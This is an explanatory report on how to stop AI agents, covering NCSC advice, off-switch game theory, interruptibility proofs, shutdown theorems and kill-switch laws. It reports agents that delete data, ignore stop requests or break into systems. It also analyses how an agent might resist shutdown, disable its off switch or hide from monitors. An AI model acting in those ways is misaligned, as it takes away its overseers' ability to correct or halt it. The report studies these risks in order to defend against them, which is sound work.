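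Many organisations may have no suitable shutdown mechanism. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. In incidents involving agents where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the agent, rather than the legal authority. The classification is only a rough guide because it depends on public reports and on the models' assessments of what could have happened.

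### Building a plug that someone can pull

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

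According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC wants organisations to always be able to halt an agent immediately when they detect an incident or somebody reports one. Because outsiders may notice the harm before the agent's owner does, the NCSC also recommends making it as easy as possible for them to trace the agent's activity to its owner.

The NCSC advises running agents only inside a robust sandbox, a restricted environment that controls what they can reach on the computer and over the network. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do and lets the operator cut off its access without the agent's cooperation. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her login is not separated from her account in this way, so stopping it may mean locking her out too. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says in the same article that someone must be able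 to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

Some of the advice relies on the agent to follow instructions. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the instructions should specify when an agent must stop and ask for approval, but it also quotes the NCSC's warning that agents may interpret instructions "in literal or unexpected ways". *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) highlights the advice not to rely on a model's built-in safety features. One user whose agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop had to end the process from her computer. An outside switch would be even more important if a system had some reason to resist being stopped.

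Even an immediate halt comes after somebody has noticed the problem. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough. Nobody could have stopped the agent in the few seconds it took to erase PocketOS's database. Preventing that would have required an automatic shutoff, or permissions that kept the agent from deleting backups.

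### Stopping is not undoing

A shutdown prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. When AISI stopped its tests, the malicious code change was already on somebody else's project. Knight still held its unwanted shares after the orders ended. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, which switching the agent off would not have recovered.

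Some of an agent's actions take effect after it has been stopped. Suppose the shop halts its agent at 10:00, but the agent has already placed 40 refunds in a file that the bank collects at 10:05. Unless someone removes the file, the money will still go out. A proper stop procedure therefore includes a list of places where instructions can wait, such as payment files, outgoing email and scheduled programs.

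The shop then has to repair what the agent changed. To reverse only the agent's changes, it needs a log of who made each one, because restoring a backup would also remove the clerks' recent edits. Payments already sent may be unrecoverable.

This problem is more extreme when developers release a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model on their own suitable computers without contacting the developer. Taking down the download page prevents new downloads from that page, but it doesn't affect existing copies. The developer can't block a user's account, because the user doesn't need one, and can't force anyone to install a safer version.

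The same is true if somebody leaks the file. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Takedown requests removed some copies, but others kept circulating.

After a developer releases a model's weights, a cloud company can still shut down a copy on its own computers, and a bank can block payments that an agent attempts, whatever model the agent uses. But nobody can stop all the copies at once or know how many there are. A developer should therefore treat releasing the weights as irreversible and do its most careful checking beforehand.

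### False trips and late stops

An emergency shutdown that triggers too easily can itself cause harm. Perez notes that stopping an escalator unnecessarily can injure its riders. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Regulators suspended the breaker after it closed the market on two days in its first week, once within half an hour of the opening. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the breaker halted trading, which made prices fall faster.

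The rule for holding a doubtful refund also applies to a shutdown. Operators should stop the system when the chance of a real fault exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Suppose a needless halt costs a trading firm $1 million, while a real fault loses $10 million a minute and takes five minutes to diagnose, so that waiting for the diagnosis costs $50 million. The firm should then stop before diagnosing if the chance of a real fault is above 1/51, or about 2%. This rule would cause many false stops, and the firm has to accept them in advance, or staff will hesitate for fear of blame.

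Combining several monitors can reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies. Suppose three programs watch the refund agent. One adds up its payments, another examines its network traffic, and the third reads its actions. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly calling for a stop on an ordinary day and a 2% chance of missing a real emergency.

| Stop when | False stop on an ordinary day | Missed emergency |
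|---|---|---|
| A single monitor calls for it | 5% | 2% |
| Any of the three calls for it | 14.3% | 0.001% |
| At least two call for it | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All three call for it | 0.01% | 5.9% |

Industrial plants often require two out of three sensors to agree before shutting down. In this example, that rule leads to fewer missed emergencies and fewer false alarms than a single monitor. The calculation assumes the monitors make mistakes independently. If all three read the same incomplete log, they may all miss the same emergency, as similar reviewers do.

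It also helps to start with a mild action. The shop could let a single monitor suspend new payments for ten minutes while a clerk looks, but require two monitors to agree before shutting down the agent completely. The NCSC takes a similar approach to automated cyber defence, where a hasty response can break a working system. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency recommends estimating the risk of each defensive action and identifying the least risky ones to automate, many of which only advise a person. This is too cautious when the harm is over in seconds, because then even a disruptive stop has to be automatic.

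### Testing the stop before it is needed

A shutdown mechanism sits idle almost all the time, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until an emergency. Engineers estimate the average chance that a mechanism will be broken when someone needs it as roughly

λ*T*/2

where λ is the number of hidden faults per year and *T* is the time between tests in years. The division by two reflects the fact that a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests. A switch that breaks once every five years (λ = 0.2) has a 10% chance of being broken if the shop tests it once a year, but only about 0.8% if it tests monthly. Software often breaks when somebody changes it, so the shop should also test the switch whenever the agent gets a new tool or login.

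Operators can test some parts of an emergency shutdown without stopping anything important. Plant engineers move an emergency valve slightly to check that it isn't stuck. Likewise, the shop can create a dummy agent, revoke its login, and check whether it can still reach the payment system.

Only a full drill tests the people as well. The shop could run a copy of the system with imaginary money, plant a fault without telling staff when, and record how long they take to detect it, decide what to do and halt the agent. If they need four minutes to notice, 11 to decide and half a minute to revoke the login, the shop should focus on speeding up the decision. Some drills should take place at night or when the usual manager is away. Somebody should also check the bank's records for new payments over the next day, since a control panel may show the agent as stopped while one of its scheduled programs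 is still running. Even 20 successful drills in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

Drills can cause accidents too. In October 2011, Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery drill. When trading resumed on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the quoting system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC later criticised Knight for only preventing the same problem from recurring. If Knight had asked which of its other systems could send wrong orders unchecked, it might have found the fault in its order software ten months before the fault cost it $460 million.

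## Whether an AI system has reason to accept shutdown

Knight Capital's software did nothing to keep itself running. An agent that can plan might, because it cannot reach almost any goal once somebody has switched it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The refund agent would need no fear of death to act on this. If it picks whichever actions lead to the most completed refunds, it will rate staying on above going off. (Researchers who write that a system "prefers" something usually mean only that it picks one option over another.)

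Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a gap in this argument. Staying on helps a system achieve most goals considered individually, but a system may have several goals, and one may be to respect people's requests. Whether it has reason to accept shutdown then depends on how it weighs those goals and what it believes about the person shutting it down.

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected or shut down by those responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem of corrigibility in 2015, also required that such a system avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. An agent that stops when someone presses the shutdown button, but ignores a loose wire behind the button, would not meet these requirements.

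### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the decision whether to accept shutdown as a game between a robot and a person. The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the shop's agent is deciding whether to cancel a batch of orders that look fraudulent. Cancelling is worth +10 to the shop if the orders are fraudulent and −10 if they are genuine, and the agent puts the chance of fraud at 0.6. Cancelling at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A fully reliable manager would allow the cancellation if the orders are fraudulent and stop it if they are genuine, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

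If the manager makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

| Manager's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | Wait |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act |

If the manager is right only 50% of the time, the agent learns nothing about the orders when she switches it off.

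More generally, when an agent thinks an action is probably right, it should wait only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. This is the earlier escalation rule, applied to cases where asking has no downside. The agent has reason to keep its off switch working because the person may know something it doesn't.

### A system that is sure of the wrong goal

Now suppose the agent is 99% sure that the orders are fraudulent, although the evidence supports only 60% confidence, and the manager errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. The true values, based on the 60% probability, are 2 for acting and 5.5 for waiting.

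If the manager said stop, an agent that had been 60% sure that the orders were fraudulent would lower its estimate to about 7%. The overconfident agent would still be 84% sure, because it would think the manager more likely to be mistaken than itself. An agent with no doubt would not change its estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an agent has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person.

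The same problem exists for goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Carey, who showed that a system with wrong starting beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction inside the framework designed to make it defer. Kaddour and colleagues found that overconfidence is also common in practice among coding agents.

Designers cannot solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because the agent in the game is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt gives it more reason to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

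The example uses a fixed error rate for simplicity, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. They acknowledge that some people, such as a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, should not have the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error. In both versions, the robot decides only once, and the person is its only source of further information. If the robot could learn about the orders from another source, it might do better by disabling the switch, investigating, and deciding for itself.

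The agent also has to estimate how reliable people are, and ordinary training data may mislead it. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that someone forced to choose may reverse her choice from one day to the next and so appear irrational. In the game, an agent has less reason to defer to someone who appears irrational.

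### What a learner makes of interruptions

The agent in the off-switch game reasons about its switch, but a simpler learner could come to avoid shutdown without any such reasoning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it receives nothing. Working outside therefore yields about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. By the same process, a robot might learn to disable its off switch, or to seek interruptions if they tended to bring it reward.

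Their remedy starts with how the stop works. The signal temporarily replaces the robot's choice of action, so the learning program treats the stop as something the robot did and not as a feature of the warehouse. Whether this is enough depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate of how much reward each action leads to, and after each step they move it towards

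reward + γ × value of the next action

where γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action available, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, going outside earns 0, carrying a box then earns 1, and a forced stop earns 0. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, however often somebody stops the robot, because carrying the box was still the best action available. Sarsa averages over what happened, so if half the trips end in a stop, it values going outside at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If indoor work is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot stays in. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating the estimate after an interruption with the action the robot would have chosen if left alone.

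Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still comes to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. Their proof requires the learner to keep trying every action often enough to learn about it, so it must sometimes ignore an interruption. In one schedule that works, the learner obeys with probability 1 − *c*/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a situation. With *c* = 1, it obeys 90% of the time by the hundredth visit and 99% by the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the learner obey more often but slows its exploration.

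*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together and that people can interrupt separately. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it works for methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often train language models with such methods, and Orseau and Armstrong's proof does not cover models trained this way. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct. A robot that behaves as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for a stop, for example by putting down a heavy box before a scheduled shutdown.

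### Why useful agents may care about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether it is possible to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems, each under seemingly harmless conditions.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers that the button stay unpressed will try to keep it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers that somebody press it will try to make that happen. The main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, favors actions that make its preferred outcome more likely, and doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

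The second theorem shows that it is difficult for an agent to escape this result by having no preference about the button. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a run, which is short if somebody presses the button early and long otherwise. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must therefore prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. So it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, which makes at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about whether anyone presses the button.

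Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. Patience also makes an agent useful, since a useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. But such an agent would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding tomorrow's 101.

The theorems show that a designer who wants to rule out resistance to shutdown must build an agent that breaks at least one of their conditions. They don't show that every capable system will resist. One option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this can ensure the agent won't interfere, because it may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or its dislike may be too weak to stop it when it could gain enough by interfering.

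Thorstad objects that the theorems don't account for the request to shut down. His dog wants to eat disgusting things from the pavement, but drops them when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it cares about the request or because the request is evidence of danger. This is a good reply for an agent with reasonable beliefs and some concern for what people want, but it doesn't help with the agent that was still 84% sure after the manager told it to stop.

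Thorstad mainly challenges the claim that people could not shut down an AI system in time to prevent an existential catastrophe, arguing that its defenders need further assumptions. He does not dispute that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. That is enough reason for a shop that lets an agent move money to prepare for such resistance.

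### Ranking the stop command first

A valuable enough task will outweigh any finite penalty an agent receives for disobeying a stop command. If the penalty is 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 is enough. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose giving the command lexical priority, which means the agent considers how well its options do the task only to choose among those that obey the command, so no amount of task value can make up for disobedience.

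This solves the problem in theory but raises others. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences, because whether the person wants the agent off depends on what she has just told it. An agent that ranks obedience above everything might also refuse to work at all if every task carries a tiny chance of making it miss a stop command. Perez notes that the proposal relies on surrounding equipment that can bring the system to a safe state.

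Thornley has explored another approach, in which the agent neither prefers one of two runs of different lengths nor is indifferent between them. A small bonus for either run would turn indifference into a preference, but it need not create one when the agent has this kind of gap in its preferences. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained small agents in this way to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long games, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. However, they don't favour the long game even when it contains far more coins, and Thorstad shows that adding coins to it can make the resulting loss as large as you like.

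Vincent Conitzer proposes, in work that Perez discusses, making shutdown the system's main goal and preventing the system from reaching it. A system too weak to break its containment would do its assigned work instead, while one strong enough to break it would shut itself down. The scheme protects people only if the developers then stop building stronger systems.

### What developers write into their models' rules

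Developers don't program preferences into language models directly. They write down how a model should behave and train it towards that description.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, generally ahead of their other values, during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid correction, retraining or shutdown. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without anyone noticing, including the model. Anthropic wants the priority to hold even when a model is confident in its own reasoning, which addresses the weakness in the off-switch game. The main objection is that a model with good values would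 have to accept even a correction that would make things worse. Anthropic acknowledges this, but judges that trusting values nobody can yet verify is the greater risk.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instead limit the model to goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. The goals it must not adopt include self-preservation and evading shutdown. OpenAI counts the pursuit of wrong goals among the main risks the Spec should reduce. But a model could learn not to value its own survival and still resist a shutdown that interrupts its task. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, has no goal beyond the one it was given, and it would avoid shutdown because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off.

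A further objection applies to both documents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) notes that the usual training methods combine all of a model's norms into a single learned score. Even if a document ranks accepting shutdown above finishing the job, such a score doesn't guarantee that the model will follow that ranking when the two conflict.

### Stops that do not need the system's agreement

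Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests. Perez observes that these results show this can happen, but not how common it is. Even a low rate could be a serious problem. Suppose an agent resists only ten of 1,000 stop orders, but those are the ten cases in which it has a badly mistaken goal. It would comply 99% of the time and still resist whenever stopping it matters most. This is plausible because the beliefs and goals that make a system misbehave are often the same ones that determine whether it will accept correction.

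Training a system to accept shutdown is still worthwhile, since a cooperative agent can finish a step safely and report what it has left undone. But the operator also needs a stop that works without cooperation. This is usually possible, Perez explains, because a model only produces output, and a separate program with its own logins turns that output into payments or deleted files. The operator can cut off that program by the means described earlier, whatever the model writes about its own shutdown, as long as the agent cannot alter those means or give itself new access.

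Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. People can shut it down regardless of its preferences, because it doesn't know that they can and can't prevent it. A more capable agent may know that it can be shut down, but its operator can still deny it access to the off switch.

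## Who may order a stop, and when a system may restart

Keeping an agent away from its off switch achieves little if nobody has the right to use it, or if the people with that right don't know anything is wrong. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping an AI system is therefore a legal problem as well as a technical one. Four things need settling in advance: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. After a stop, somebody also has to decide when the system may run again.

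### Two models withdrawn from everyone

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable 5 added classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

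Perez reports that the government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards, but did not publish the directive or disclose any specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

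Anthropic had the technical means to stop its models, and the dispute was about the legal authority and process for ordering a stop. The order relied on export controls, which exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, not to halt faulty systems. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process for doing so.

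### Incidents that nobody stopped

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Each model worked without access to the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements partly by his own judgment and partly by rules he had set beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

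In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A later apology, repair or lawsuit did not count. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, after the harm was over.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. In 76 of them, the decision was private, such as a company withdrawing its product. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and an automatic mechanism inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

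Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 incidents, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either nobody had built the technical means, or the means existed and nobody had the legal authority to make the owner use them.

| | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
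| **Kind of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Kind of system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority to order a stop. Critics documented its errors and racial skew and challenged it in court, but neither the courts nor anyone else halted its use.

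Overall, authority was missing in 80% of the 632 cases, but much of that result comes from one coding rule. Perez decided in advance to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. He acknowledges that no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand, so a reader might call many of these gaps technical. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 had counted as technical, authority would have been missing in about 41% of cases.

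The finding about agents also mostly concerns physical machines. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. A car that fails to detect a truck needs better sensors, whereas a shop can often stop a refund agent by revoking its login. The table therefore doesn't show what is usually missing when a software agent goes wrong.

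The two models found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle, so the 80% figure does not mean that four in five harmful systems are unstoppable. A system that somebody stops quickly may also never appear in the news or the database. In about 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

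### Who has the authority

Perez then surveyed 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop a system or service.

| Law | Who acts | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When that person decides to | The system, in a safe state |
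| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | It has reason to think that use as instructed presents a risk | Its own use |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system or service |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | An investigation finds a violation | The violation, which may mean the service |
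| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The system |
| China, generative AI measures | Regulators | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |
| China, human-like AI measures | The provider | It discovers a major security threat | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The system's provider | A licensee removes its ability to label AI-made content | The licensee's use |

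Article 14(4)(e) requires a high-risk system to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but no public authority may use it. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, and may give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can require the same of the developer of a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to removing a risky product from the market than to stopping an agent while it is doing harm, such as emptying a bank account.

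Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Korea's older law comes closer to an emergency power. The head of any central agency can request a shutdown from a developer, provider or user, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that an arrangement this dispersed would work in an emergency. The minister can also only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so an agency might request the shutdown of a system that doesn't have one.

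The survey's headline number, seven out of 40, understates how much law exists. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem, and another 12 are international instruments, technical standards and company policies, most of them voluntary. The seven are nearly half of the remaining 15. The survey also leaves out laws on activities that now use AI, such as driving. California's motor vehicle department didn't need an AI law to suspend the company Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021. Still, no law in the survey covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, where an operator might have to act if an agent escaped.

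### Bills in the US Congress

No American law written for AI lets a public authority halt a running system. Several bills would change this or require developers to prepare for a stop. None had become law by late November 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require large developers to be able to stop their models, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to | In a House committee |
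| AI Emergency Button Act | Require developers to build a shutdown mechanism, and leave its use to them | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September; House bill of the same name introduced on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking agents and revoking their access | Introduced in the House on 15 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House in July |

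News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) explains that Republican Rand Paul objected when the Emergency Button Act's sponsor, fellow Republican John Kennedy, asked for unanimous consent to speed it through. The Senate did not vote the bill down. The dates for the House version and the Stop Rogue AI Act come from ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the power in the FRONTIER Act.

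The proposed AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest towards giving government the power to stop a running system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

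Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the government's order, and the government would not get a switch of its own. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. Officials might first require the company to block some users, cut the system's computing power or disable one ability. They could then use audits, operating data or inspections to check that it had complied.

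The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but that President Trump had said before the election that he would refuse to sign Democratic bills. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals to require such switches.

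### Should governments have this power?

Lieu argues that AI systems now carry out financial transactions, control transport and conduct cyber operations, and that some may resist human intervention. He wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down a dangerous system. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, also supports the bill and told Giella that the risk of catastrophe is urgent and affects all Americans.

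Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks this debate is premature. He said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. But a public power to stop a system can be useful even when the system doesn't resist shutdown, because its owner may choose not to stop it if the harm falls on somebody else.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use an AI kill switch law quickly enough, and more likely to misuse it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

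He is probably right about speed in many cases. Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and no official could have intervened in the nine seconds it took an agent to erase PocketOS's database. An order could still help when harm continues for days or a company denies it.

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio raised another objection, telling ITPro that withdrawing a model could disrupt many businesses' work overnight and that a power triggered too readily could cause economic harm. Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection applies more to a broad mandate than to the Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds would exclude most medical software. However, a hospital could still lose access to a covered model it relied on.

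Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, doubts that a single order could work, because AI runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This is a good reason not to rely on one order to one developer. Perez instead concludes from the same difficulty that the law should also let an agency give orders to data centres, hosting services and the gateways through which agents reach their tools.

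The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports both sides. The order took the model away from everyone because of evidence that nobody outside could examine, which is the kind of overreach Thierer fears. But the government acted without a kill switch law, so rejecting such a law would not leave it powerless. A statute could at least require the government to give reasons and allow an appeal. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and receive an answer within five days, and a federal appeals court could then review the order. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, which is a serious weakness in a power so open to misuse.

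### What evidence is enough

Laws that provide for a stop must also specify what triggers it. The triggers in the Kill Switch Act include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Perez notes that the government could act only after such an incident, not when one was merely imminent. This protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it is a poor rule for irreversible harm.

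Article 26(5) of the EU's law sets a lower threshold for stopping: an organisation must suspend its use of a system once it has reason to think the system poses a risk. However, the organisation itself decides whether it has such a reason, and it monitors the system according to the provider's instructions.

Leaving the decision to a company is risky even if the company calculates honestly. Suppose a needless withdrawal would cost a developer $50 million, and leaving a faulty model running would do $950 million of damage. By the rule for emergency stops given earlier, the developer should withdraw the model if the chance of a fault is above 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. But if the developer would have to pay for only $50 million of the damage, it would be better off waiting until the chance is above 50%. This calculation ignores customers' losses from a needless withdrawal, which would raise the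 5% threshold. Making developers liable for more of the damage would narrow the gap between the two thresholds, and so would giving the decision to somebody else.

Some laws require evidence to be collected but don't specify who should act on it. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the recipient should do next, or ensures that it has the knowledge and power to intervene.

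### Whose knowledge counts

Most of the evidence about an AI model comes from the company that built it. The company designs the tests, interprets the results and decides how much outsiders may see, and it earns money from keeping the model in use. Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment and also be good at obscuring evidence. The policy calls for very high standards of evidence in that case, but Perez considers this a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

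Banks, hospitals and other organisations that use a model often see its failures first, as airlines do with aircraft they did not build. But airlines employ engineers who can inspect the aircraft, they monitor flight data, and independent investigators examine accidents. A hospital usually cannot inspect the model it uses. Under EU law, it must stop using the model if it suspects a risk, but it has no say in whether the model keeps running elsewhere. It must inform the provider of a serious incident before it informs the authorities.

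Perez proposes that organisations should see the provider's tests and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time. If an organisation presents credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority should have to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This would help a hospital whose records show a pattern that the provider's tests missed. It would also bring in weak or mistaken reports, so the authority would need staff who could distinguish them from credible ones.

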